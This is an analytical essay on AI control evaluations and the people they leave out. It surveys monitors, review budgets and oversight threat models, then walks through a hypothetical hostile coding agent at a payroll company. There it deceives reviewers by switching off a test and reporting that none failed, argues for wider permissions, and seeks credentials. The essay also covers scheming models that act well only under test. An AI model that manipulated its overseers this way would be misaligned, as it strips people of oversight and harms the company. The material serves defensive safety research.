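# People as targets that AI control evaluations leave out

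## What an AI control evaluation measures

An AI control evaluation tests whether safeguards prevent harm when the AI is assumed to be trying to cause it. Companies that build AI use these tests to judge the protections around their agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools to write and run code, move files, and call online services. The tests grew out of AI control, a branch of AI safety research that studies how to get useful work from a system whose aims may differ from those of its developers.

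Most control evaluations take place in a closed software environment, where the AI can do damage only through its tools. A real deployment also includes people, such as those who assign the agent's tasks, approve its riskier steps, or can reset passwords. A hostile AI could try to cause harm through these people, and these evaluations leave that possibility out.

*Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) describes the basic method as instructing a model to attempt harmful acts and measuring how often the monitoring system catches it before an attack succeeds. Its examples of harmful acts are quietly adding a security hole to a program, stealing login credentials and sabotaging an experiment. Developers now typically run such tests, in software settings that researchers built for the purpose.

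### Why assume a hostile AI

Developers train their models to do what people intend, a goal researchers call alignment. They cannot yet guarantee the result, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Incidents during 2026 showed that agents sometimes do not behave as intended.

One response is to test whether a model is well-behaved by putting it in situations where it could cheat or do damage, and counting how often it does. The textbook chapter *Control Evaluations* calls this a propensity evaluation, because it measures what a model tends to do, as opposed to a capability evaluation, which measures what the model can do. This works if the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. A scheming model, one that hides its real aims while working towards them, would have good reason to behave better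 in the test. It could pass every test and misbehave only where it expected nobody to notice. Current models already have one of the abilities this would require. They can often tell a test from real use, which makes test results less trustworthy, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, points out.

A control evaluation relies less on the model's good faith. The testers tell the model to attack, or construct attacks for it, and look at what the safeguards do. Whether it would have attacked of its own accord never comes up. (Test awareness can still do some damage here. A model that held back its best attacks would make the safeguards look better than they are, so the testers have to get full effort out of it.)

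The speaker in *AI Control*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, frames the choice in terms of probability. The chance of a disaster caused by scheming is

P(scheming) × P(disaster | scheming),

where the term on the right is the chance of disaster given that the model is scheming. Control research tries to shrink that term. The speaker's reason for working on it is practical: the open questions are then about what the model is able to do, and those are much easier to answer than questions about its motives.

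Security departments have long reasoned this way about staff. Banks count the tills even when they don't suspect their tellers of theft. Google DeepMind made the same comparison in June 2026, when it published a plan for the agents it uses in-house. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) treats an untrusted agent as a potential insider threat, much like a rogue employee who already has access to the office. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Shah's version of the question: "If the first line of defense—alignment—fails, how can we mitigate harm anyway?"

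The hostility is a planning assumption. Google DeepMind says truly dangerous autonomous agents are not here yet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). When the company monitored a million coding tasks, most of the flagged behavior came from agents that had misread an instruction or pursued a user's goal too eagerly.

### Who takes part

The AI being tested is called the untrusted model, which means only that its intentions may be hostile. *Extending control evaluations to non scheming threats* uses "untrusted" to mean plausibly scheming and "trusted" to mean very likely not scheming. The untrusted model is usually the more capable one, since people want to use that model and have the most trouble vouching for it. Evaluators give it an ordinary job, such as a programming task, and the tools to do it. In the attack runs, they also give it a harmful goal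 to pursue alongside that job.

A monitor is a weaker or more trusted AI that scores how suspicious the untrusted model's actions are. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), by November 2026 monitors were the main form of oversight for the agents that developers deploy internally.

Human review comes last and is used sparingly. The review budget is the limited number of actions that people can check. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that in a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, an early model for the field, the safeguards could send 2% of the AI's runs to human review, or 200 out of 10,000, because such review is expensive. The budget also limits how sensitive the monitor can be. Real attacks are rare, so nearly everything a monitor flags in deployment will be harmless, and the deployer has to set the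 alarm threshold so that false alarms do not use up the reviewers' time.

AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* describes a control evaluation as a game between two teams of researchers. The red team designs a model to cause harm and get past the controls, and the blue team builds the monitoring and other protections. The red team has advantages that a real scheming model would lack. It knows exactly what the safeguards are, can spend weeks on one attack, and can learn from failures, whereas a deployed AI might not get another attempt after its first failure. *Control Evaluations* concludes that the red team's attacks probably mark an upper limit on what a scheming model could manage. That limit can hold only for the actions the test allows.

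The moves that a control evaluation tests depend on its threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what needs protecting. Google DeepMind's threat model covers loss of control (for instance, an AI setting up a hidden copy of itself that nobody monitors), sabotage of the work the AI has been given, and direct harm such as destroying critical assets. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 covers only threats "caused largely by model actions" and excludes those in which intentional harm by humans plays a central role. A case in which an AI misleads a person into causing harm does not fit clearly into either category, because the person takes the decisive action without intending the harm.

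A threat model can also include attacks that its tests don't cover. Shah told Kahn that an agent could commit sabotage through persuasion, by presenting flawed results and hiding the flaws so that users draw the wrong conclusions. Evaluators can measure this only if the test includes a user.

### Safety and usefulness as numbers

Measured safety is the share of attempts at harm that the safeguards stop in the test, under the strongest attack the red team found. Suppose the red team tries several attacks and makes 100 attempts with the most successful one, of which the safeguards stop 90. Measured safety is then 90%, even if the safeguards stopped every attempt made with the weaker attacks.

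The figure means that if the model attempted an attack of this sort, it would succeed about one time in ten. It does not mean that one deployment in ten ends in harm, since the model may have no hostile aims. The overall risk also depends on what the developer does after catching an attack. If the developer withdraws the model the first time the safeguards stop an attack, the chance that any attack succeeds before then is 10%. If the developer only blocks each attack and keeps using the model, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

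The results of a control evaluation depend heavily on how testers generate the attacks. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method. Results from a separate test environment may also transfer poorly to a deployment, which has its own codebases, services and tasks. This concern prompted the paper *Simulated Control Evals* (2026).

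Usefulness is how much of its ordinary work the agent still does with the safeguards in place. If it completes 80 of 100 harmless tasks when left alone and 76 under supervision, the safeguards have reduced its usefulness by 5%. Testers report usefulness next to safety because either is easy to achieve alone. A developer could make an agent perfectly safe by blocking every action, but it would then do no work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the possible trade-off between stronger safeguards and usefulness among the challenges for policymakers. More human review is not always worth the expense. In an example from *Control Evaluations*, having people audit 1% of outputs instead of 0.1% may add very little safety and considerable cost. Developers can use such results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given deployment is acceptably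 safe.

### What the set-up assumes about people

For all the care that goes into the attacks, the people in a typical control evaluation are sketches.

An AI control evaluation assumes that the auditor, the person who reviews flagged actions, always judges them correctly, so an attack that reaches review counts as stopped. *Control Evaluations* treats human audits as scarce but high-confidence verification. Sometimes a model takes the human auditor's place, as OpenAI's GPT-4 did in the 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues. Real reviewers can be much less accurate than evaluations assume, at least on hard material. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people had up to 90 minutes per case to judge whether a researcher had sabotaged a project, and their verdicts were not significantly better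 than chance.

Barzdukas and Nguyen observe in *Remote Control*, an abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, that control evaluations typically include an untrusted model, a monitor and a small budget of human review, but no user. At most, the user is represented by an instruction at the start of the run, after which the model hears from no one. So there is no user who can answer the model's questions, change their mind, or do something unwise on their own computer.

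In a company, a colleague owns the database, an administrator grants access and a manager signs off the release. The test environment of a control evaluation includes the database but none of these people. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* states the premise openly when it calls the untrusted model's actions "the only place harm can enter". The phrase is fair as a contrast with misuse, where a human user may be the attacker, since a message to a colleague is also an action and a monitor could score it. But the test has no colleague to read the message, so the message has no effect and there is no harm to count.

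### Why the simplifications were reasonable

Human review becomes costly, slow and inconsistent when testers apply it to every transcript, tool use and new version of an agent, as *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) notes. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, it took 104 audits to cover 22 research records. At the full 90 minutes each, that comes to 156 hours of skilled work, not counting the time to write up verdicts. A team that wants to compare several versions of a safeguard against several attacks, with 100 attempts apiece, cannot spend that much time on every round of testing.

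Another advantage of software is that a tester can reset it, restoring the files after each run so that the next model meets exactly the same situation. People remember what they saw in earlier runs. Shenoy and colleagues had to make sure that no auditor saw two records of the same experiment, and auditors who took on a second case had already learned the right answer to their first. If the reviewers change or improve between two runs, a better score may be weak evidence about the safeguard.

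A control evaluation is designed to produce real attempts at harm. *Simulated Control Evals* points out that an attack on live systems risks causing the harm that the evaluation should measure. An attack on a person carries the same risk. An experimenter testing whether a hostile AI can mislead employees should also get their consent, but employees who know what they have consented to no longer quite represent ordinary employees.

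Accidents in 2026 strengthened the case for sealed tests. Lu (2026) warns in *Safe AI Evaluation* that AI systems can cause harm during evaluation even to organisations that do not train, evaluate or host the model. In August, AISI reported such an incident in its own work. Agents in a test of hacking ability had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests and tightened controls on internet access before resuming them.

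The early tests had little need for a user, since nobody was waiting for a reply when the AI's job was to solve a set programming problem. An agent inside a company does work for people, but Flynn, who heads security and privacy at Google DeepMind, told Kahn that as more of the work becomes automated, it can be hard to say which person an agent is working for.

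## The people around a deployed AI agent and what they can authorise

The colleagues a control evaluation leaves out can do things the agent cannot. If the agent has no permission to run a command, an engineer with permission can run it instead.

Companies and regulators often say that a supervised agent has a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers very different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching the agent work, interrupting it, inspecting the result and investigating an accident afterwards. If an agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible, the person learns of the decision but has no say in it.

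AI agents routinely interact with people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions and could see only part of each set-up. Anthropic also found that when its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work of its own accord, it was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, asking for missing passwords or access in 12%, and asking for approval in 11%. An employee therefore has little reason to find it odd when an agent asks for a password.

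### Roles and powers

The table lists the people an agent may reach. An approver decides whether an agent's action can run, and a maintainer decides which changes go into a shared software project. The last column assumes a company that keeps good records.

| Person | How the agent reaches them | What they can do that it cannot | What they can see without relying on its account |
|---|---|---|---|
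| User | Conversation and finished work | Set the goal, hand over passwords and documents, act on the results | Their own knowledge of the task; the files the agent changed |
| Approver | Permission requests during a task | Let a blocked action run | The exact command, if the request shows it |
| Code reviewer or maintainer | Proposed changes and the descriptions attached to them | Put code into a product or a public project | The code itself; tests that the agent did not write |
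| Security and infrastructure staff | Access requests, often passed on by a colleague | Issue credentials, open network connections, change the monitoring | Server and network logs that the agent cannot edit |
| Auditor of flagged actions | The record of a run that the monitor flagged | Clear a suspicious action or raise the alarm | Logged commands and their effects |
| Manager | Reports and results, mostly through staff | Set standing permissions, budgets and the amount of checking | Costs, incident reports, conversations with staff |
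| Outside evaluator | Test runs, and documents from the company | Give a judgement that customers or regulators rely on | Tests of their own, if the company allows them |
| Stranger online | Email, forums, code-hosting sites | Accept code, disclose information or spend money outside the company's safeguards | Often only the messages and a public profile |

One person often fills several of these roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions and judging whether each step is safe. Other deployments separate the roles. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a customer service agent that the Chinese company Alibaba introduced in 2024. The customer is the user, and a designated employee supervises each chat the agent handles and can take it over.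 Since supervisors cannot read everything, software flags the chats that seem to be going wrong. Alibaba limited the agent to standardised problems, which made up less than 10% of all chats at the time of the experiment.

Several people in the table never talk to the agent. An infrastructure engineer may know of it only from a colleague's request for access, and a manager only from a report on how much time it saved. The agent can still affect their decisions because it supplied the information their colleagues passed on.

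The last column matters because agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that hide failures. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can independently see what the agent is doing. A complete record does not guarantee this. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Checking their work would have meant reading 7,230 words. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

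Managers affect the system less often than approvers do, but their decisions last longer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends using the risk and reversibility of an action to determine when a person must decide, and relaxing the approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. That is sensible for an agent that merely makes mistakes, but a scheming model could behave well for a while to get the requirements relaxed.

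### Four conditions for effective oversight

An attacker who wants to misuse an AI system might start with the people who oversee it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines that possibility. It takes its account of what an overseer needs from an earlier paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. On this account, an overseer needs four things to be effective, and nothing more: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

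Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button on a factory robot gives a person this power. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a pseudo-option, because the person only seems to have a choice. An AI can persuade an overseer to give up causal power, for instance by letting the agent act first and report later, even though no argument can break the button itself.

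Epistemic access means that the overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They have to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. This is probably the condition an AI can most easily influence. An approval request that leaves out one important fact can mislead even an alert, honest approver.

A person has self-control if they can decide on any course of action open to them and then carry it out. Most of the paper's examples are things that affect the overseer's state of mind, such as lack of sleep or a job too dull to hold anyone's attention. Ditz and colleagues add threats, because a threatened overseer does what someone else wants.

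An overseer has fitting intentions for the role if they want to reduce risk while giving due weight to other interests. A bribe can corrupt these intentions, and so can a conflict between two duties, as when a personnel manager has to find the best applicants and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. An overseer may also change their mind in good faith. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes employees who sincerely come to believe that an AI deserves more freedom and argue for it inside the company.

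Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An approver whom an agent has deceived about the essential facts lacked epistemic access, so by this view they are not responsible, although the company's records will still show that they approved the action. Passi and Singh use an existing term, "moral crumple zones", for people who end up taking the blame for failures that others shaped.

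### The threat model

Ditz and colleagues treat human oversight like a computer application and use threat modelling, a standard method in computer security, to look for its weak points. The analyst maps the system, lists possible threats, chooses countermeasures and then checks for gaps.

Their data-flow diagram shows who sends what to whom among six parts: the AI system, its users, the overseers, the overseers' software, their superiors, and an external advisory board. Users send inputs to the AI, receive its outputs, and can report problems directly to the overseers. The AI sends operating data to the overseers, who can correct it or shut it down. The overseers feed this data into their software, which helps them decide what to do. They report to their superiors, who give them instructions, and the advisory board supplies guidelines.

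A privilege boundary is a line on this diagram that separates parties with different rights. In ordinary software, these are rights to write data or run programs. Ditz and colleagues add the right to intervene in what someone else is doing. They find boundaries between the users and the AI, the users and the overseers, the AI and the overseers, the overseers and their superiors, and the overseers and the advisory board. Superiors have the most privilege, followed in order by overseers, the AI and users. The board has none within the system.

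This ranking suits a public service, where an outside user should have few rights. Inside a company, the person using a coding agent often has more access than the agent and also oversees it. That makes this user a far more valuable target than the users in the diagram.

The next step is to list what needs protection. This includes the overseers' login details, the users' data, and the usual computer security aims of keeping information confidential, correct and available. It also includes the four conditions for effective oversight, so an attack that misleads the overseer counts as successful even if every computer keeps running normally.

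Ditz and colleagues look for threats using STRIDE, a 1999 checklist named after the initials of its six categories. The table gives an example of each category.

| Category | Example | Conditions at risk | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: acting under a false identity | An attacker steals an overseer's login | Self-control | Staff training, encryption, intrusion detection |
| Tampering: altering a system or its data | An attacker corrupts the AI's training data, so that overseers misjudge how it will behave | Epistemic access | Transparency about components, red teaming |
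| Repudiation: forbidden operations that poor tracking fails to expose | An outsider bribes or threatens an overseer, who then alters the logs | All four | Red teaming, transparency, training against bribery and coercion |
| Information disclosure: reading data without permission | An attacker intercepts data on its way to the overseers | None directly | Encryption |
| Denial of service: cutting off legitimate users | A flood of traffic separates the overseers from the AI | Epistemic access, causal power | Network management, intrusion detection |
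| Elevation of privilege: gaining rights beyond one's own | An attacker gets the AI to override the overseers' interventions | Causal power | Red teaming, transparency |

The paper lists a stolen login as a loss of self-control because someone else then acts in the overseer's name. This stretches the original definition, since the overseer's own mind is unaffected. The countermeasures are a minimum, and the paper does not estimate how likely each attack is or how much damage it would do. Anyone applying the model to a real deployment would have to add those estimates.

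### When the overseen AI is the source

Ditz and colleagues mainly consider outside attackers, such as criminals seeking a ransom or a hostile government. They consider a scheming AI in two places. Under spoofing, an agent uses its tools to find an overseer's credentials and then acts as the overseer. Under repudiation, it becomes an insider threat that carries out forbidden operations and covers them up in the logs. In both cases the AI gets around the overseer by technical means. In this analysis, only human attackers use bribery, coercion or social engineering (deceiving or pressuring someone into giving access, information or approval). The paper expects agents to find new ways of deceiving oversight, but none of the threats it describes involves an AI talking its overseer into something.

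Dassanayake and colleagues consider a misaligned AI working inside the company that developed it, where people in many roles and at many levels of seniority use it every day. An employee it had persuaded could widen its access, give it sensitive information or, at worst, copy its weights out of the company. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

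Some of the countermeasures in the table do much less against such an AI. Encryption stops third parties from reading or changing messages between the AI and an overseer, but the AI itself sends and receives those messages. Intrusion detection is meant to catch unauthorised access, which the agent doesn't need because the company has already given it access. Staff training would help somewhat, but it teaches people to notice false identities and improper requests, and the agent can use its own name and ask for the kind of access it often needs.

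The privilege boundary also offers less protection. It stops the agent from using its overseers' rights, but an overseer who agrees to help uses those rights legitimately. The logs then show an overseer acting within their authority.

Finally, the overseers may have no independent source of information. In the data-flow diagram, they learn about the AI from its operating data, from software that analyses the same data, and from users, who may have got their information from the AI. Ditz and colleagues remark that the operating data could go straight to the overseers' software without changing the model, since it would cross no new boundary. If the AI is hostile, who produces the data matters much more than how it reaches the overseers. They can check the agent against a separate program's record of every command, but not against the agent's own progress report.

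A company has some advantages over its own AI that it lacks against a stranger. It can record everything the agent writes to staff, limit whom the agent may contact, test it beforehand and switch it off. These measures help only if someone has thought of influence on staff as a threat. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a 2026 paper, compares a safety case for a company called RobotCorp with guidance on insider risk from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. The safety case assumed a misaligned AI and relied on monitoring to detect its actions, but did not cover the possibility that the AI might influence employees. The comparison also showed that an AI and a person can create an insider risk together, and that the person may not realise they are taking part.

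### A coding agent in a mid-sized company

A developer at a hypothetical 300-person company that sells payroll software asks a coding agent to speed up the monthly export that sends salary payments to the banks. As in a control evaluation, we assume that the agent is trying to cause harm.

The developer both uses the agent and approves its actions. Claude Code, for instance, asks the user to approve each action unless they change the settings. The most harmful thing the developer can permit is for the agent to act without asking, because it can then do anything the developer's login allows, which may include reading employees' bank details. Anthropic found that new users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many of them were evidently still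 watching.

A second developer reviews the code. They could let a hidden flaw into the payment export, which would be serious, but a later reviewer might still find it. Approving a change to the release process that lets future code go out without review would be worse. Some companies would have no second developer to review the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 21% relied on another developer to check the agent's code. Half required extra human review for high-risk changes, which depends on someone recognising that a change is high-risk.

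The first developer tells the infrastructure engineer that the agent needs access to the live database. The most harmful response would be to issue a permanent administrator credential, because the agent could then copy or delete every customer's salary records, even after the task was over. The engineer can independently work out how much access the task needs and issue a credential that only allows reading test data and expires the same day.

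If the monitor flags something, a security analyst acts as the auditor. Clearing one harmful action by mistake lets that action through. The worst outcome is that the analyst takes the alert for a recurring false alarm and tells the monitor to ignore all actions of that kind. A good log would help the analyst decide, but only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did. (The respondents were not a representative sample, and they were describing their own habits.)

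The engineering manager sees that the export project finished early. They could make its broad access and automatic approval the rule for every team, which would extend one developer's risky choice to the whole company.

The agent may also deal with people outside the company. Suppose the export uses a free compression library that a volunteer maintains. The volunteer could do the most harm by accepting malicious code from the agent, because the code would then reach every company that uses the library. In the incident that AISI reported in August, an agent pressed an open-source maintainer to approve malicious code (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). An outside security firm that checks the company once a year could declare the set-up safe based on records the agent compiled, and customers would then trust the company with more data.

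A serious failure could happen without anyone being careless. The developer passes on a request for access that seems reasonable, the engineer grants it because they trust the developer, and the analyst sees a valid credential in use. Ditz and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight for an eye clinic where doctors both use and oversee a diagnostic AI. They reason that a doctor might neglect oversight that would expose their own mistake. The payroll company could also require three people to agree before an agent gets access to live data, but this would protect the company only if at least one of them checked something other than the agent's description of what it needed.

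## Persuasion, deception, social engineering and deference told apart

At the payroll company, the infrastructure engineer gave the agent access to live data because the request seemed reasonable. The agent may have lied about what it needed, or it may have told the truth and argued well. It may also have simply asked, and the engineer was too busy to check. The agent gets the same access in each case, but the company would have to fix different things and blame different people.

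Researchers disagree on how to use the terms for these differences. "Manipulation" is the most problematic term, because some authors count an honest argument as a kind of manipulation and others define the two as opposites.

### A taxonomy for a hostile AI

Dassanayake and colleagues use "manipulation" to mean any attempt by a misaligned AI to sway its developer's employees towards outcomes that benefit the AI and harm the employees or the company. They divide it into incentivisation, persuasion and deception.

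Incentivisation changes what an employee stands to gain or lose, so that doing what the AI wants becomes the rational choice. A positive incentive, such as a bribe, is inducement, and a negative one, such as blackmail, is coercion. The employee may fully understand the situation.

Persuasion uses argument or rhetoric to change the employee's beliefs or values, so that they act of their own accord. Rational persuasion offers reasons that are valid or at least look valid. Non-rational persuasion works through social, emotional or cognitive biases.

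Deception gives the employee a false belief, which leads them to take the action. It is explicit if the AI makes false claims and implicit if it leaves out contrary evidence. A single attack can combine several categories. For example, a threat based on invented evidence is both deception and coercion.

The categories also differ in how easily a monitor could recognise them. Dassanayake and colleagues expect bribes and threats to be the easiest, since the AI usually has to spell them out. They expect rational persuasion to be much harder, because clear and well-structured reasoning is what people want from an assistant. To recognise implicit deception, the monitor has to notice that information is missing, which it can rarely do unless it already has that information. They leave testing these expectations to later work.

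### Where the definitions disagree

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion relies on incentives a person cannot resist, such as a threat of violence, and exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is influence that a person can resist, at least in theory.

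They divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs, but manipulation can also work without falsehood, for instance by playing on someone's emotions.

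Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes a simpler distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them. The table shows how the three accounts would label the same behaviour.

| What the AI does | Dassanayake and colleagues | El-Sayed and colleagues | Simon |
|---|---|---|---|
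| Gives sound reasons and accurate evidence | Manipulation, if the AI is misaligned (rational persuasion) | Rational persuasion | Persuasion |
| Plays on a bias without any falsehood | Manipulation (non-rational persuasion) | Manipulation, as a form of persuasion | No clear place |
| Makes a false claim | Manipulation (explicit deception) | Manipulation (deception) | Manipulation |
| Threatens someone | Manipulation (coercion) | Coercion, which is not persuasion | No clear place |

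The confusion is older than these three works. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on the subject, notes that some authors use "persuasion" for both rational and manipulative influence, and others only for rational influence.

The authors disagree partly because they have different purposes. El-Sayed and colleagues care about whether influence respects a person's ability to reason, as a good argument does. Dassanayake and colleagues want to protect a company from an AI that they assume is hostile, and such an AI could use a good argument as readily as a lie. Their view of the danger is the right one for a control evaluation. But their label, "manipulation", is awkward because it depends on the AI's goals. The same message would be manipulation from a misaligned agent and ordinary advice from an aligned one, and nobody could tell which from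 the text.

El-Sayed and colleagues' narrower sense of "manipulation" is more useful because an evaluator can apply their categories to a transcript without knowing the AI's goals. This still takes judgement, and they admit that the categories are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

Rational persuasion can cause harm. In another of their examples, someone has good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and can't know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Rational persuasion can also be effective. In an experiment that Simon describes, the models that put more facts in their answers changed people's minds more.

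### Whether deception needs intent

By the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. This definition is hard to apply to an AI, because researchers disagree about whether AIs have beliefs and wants.

One response is to define deception by its effects. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and colleagues, counts an AI as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting something other than the truth. The AI does not strictly need to have the goal of causing those beliefs. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also defines deception by its effects, but adds that the false beliefs must change people's behaviour in the AI's favour.

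Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that behaviour alone is not enough to show deceit. He imagines a program that flips two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program announces that it will make the trade and hide it. Judged by results, that would count as deceit, even though the program did not choose to hide the trade because of what the user would then believe. Shkolnikov therefore reserves "deceit" for misrepresentation with intent to mislead. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, also sets a stricter standard than Park and colleagues, requiring that the system privately hold an accurate picture while it misleads someone else.

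An agent can intend an outcome without consciously wishing for it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a test by Ward and colleagues, which treats an outcome as intentional if it is the reason the agent chose one policy over another. The test is whether the agent would still have a reason to prefer its policy if the outcome were guaranteed whatever it did. For example, an agent might leave a failed check out of a progress report, after which the engineer grants it access. If the agent would have been just as willing to mention the failure had access been certain, it left the failure out to get access. Access was not its reason if it would have preferred the shorter report anyway.

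Experimenters can approximate this by changing the incentives. Shkolnikov compares an AI that made a forbidden trade with one that did not. The first can protect its gains by denying the trade, but the second gains nothing by confessing to a trade it never made. If a model favours only the profitable falsehood, that is some evidence that the benefit of misleading people affects its choices. A model that favours both may simply be unreliable.

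Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system can learn manipulative behaviour its designers never intended, by imitating manipulative text or because its training rewards users' approval. Definitions of manipulation also differ. El-Sayed and colleagues defined manipulative output by its likely effect on users. Two years later, a team with two of the same members, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), wrote in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that manipulation "deliberately" circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason.

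Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, accommodate the disagreement by defining deception in terms of its effect and treating its origin as a separate question for experiments. A model could make the same false claim to a user, such as that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it, because it has learned to produce plausible sentences, because training rewarded it for agreeing with users, or because it has a goal that the user's false belief would serve. They call the first two origins behavioural deception and the third strategic deception.

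### Social engineering and deference

Security specialists use "social engineering" to mean attacks on people. The definitions collected in the *social engineering* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, all involve tricking or deceiving someone, usually to get information or access. The definition should also include pressure, because a threatened engineer can hand over a password without believing anything false.

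Social engineering is defined by its aim as well as its means. An agent that exaggerates how much time it has saved is deceiving its manager, but this is social engineering only if the agent is trying to get access, information or approval. An honest request for a password, made without pressure, is not social engineering, even if granting it would be a mistake.

A person defers to an AI when they adopt its choice without judging it independently, whether or not the AI tried to bring that about. Deference is broader than overreliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as adopting an output that is wrong, or delegating when one shouldn't. Someone who accepts a correct calculation without checking it has deferred to the AI but come to no harm. If they also accept the next calculation and it is wrong, they have overrelied on the AI.

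### Five cases

Real incidents often fit several of these terms, or none of them exactly. The table applies the terms to five situations that could arise at the payroll company. The last column shows whether the score from a control evaluation that leaves people out could make the deployment look safer than it is, even if the AI intends no harm.

| Case | Kind of influence | Is a person the target? | Must the AI intend it? | Could the score mislead without intent? |
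|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent argues honestly for wider permissions | Rational persuasion | Yes | It intends to convince, not necessarily to harm | Yes, if the test keeps permissions fixed |
| A summary has only true sentences but omits the one that matters | Implicit deception, or an innocent omission | Yes, if the agent means to mislead the reader | Definitions differ | Yes, if the reader relies on the summary |
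| A tired approver clicks yes | Deference | No, though a person decides | No | Yes, if the test assumes a careful approver |
| Hidden text misleads a person's AI assistant | Prompt injection | No, the target is an AI | No, an outsider may have written the text | Yes, if the test contains no such text |
| A user asks for harm and the agent complies | Misuse | No, the request comes from a person | No | Only if someone takes the score to cover misuse |

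Suppose the agent tells the engineering manager that waiting for approvals took up four of the nine hours it spent on the export. It proposes running routine commands without asking and describes the risks fairly. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude's behavior list well-reasoned argument among the legitimate ways to change someone's mind. A hostile agent could send the same message to get permissions it intends to use later.

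In a typical control evaluation, the testers set the permissions and there is no manager to change them. Safeguards might stop 90% of attacks when every command needs approval, but that figure no longer applies once an agent in deployment gets a manager to drop the requirement, even if the agent only wanted to finish sooner.

In the misleading summary, the agent tells the second developer, who reviews the code, that the export now runs twice as fast and that no test failed. Both claims are true, but the agent has switched off the test that catches duplicate payments. Dassanayake and colleagues would call this implicit deception. Shi and colleagues would also see pragmatic distortion, their term for misleading with a true statement through framing or implication, since "no test failed" suggests that every test ran.

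Only some gaps in a summary are deceptive. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, assesses deception by behaviour. It counts silence as concealment only if the agent knew the missing fact, the fact was material, and leaving it out would give the user a false understanding. An agent that relied on a faulty tool, with no reason to suspect the fault, would not count as deceptive. Anthropic draws a related distinction between Claude's weak duty to volunteer information, which other considerations can outweigh, and its stronger duty not to deceive, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis.

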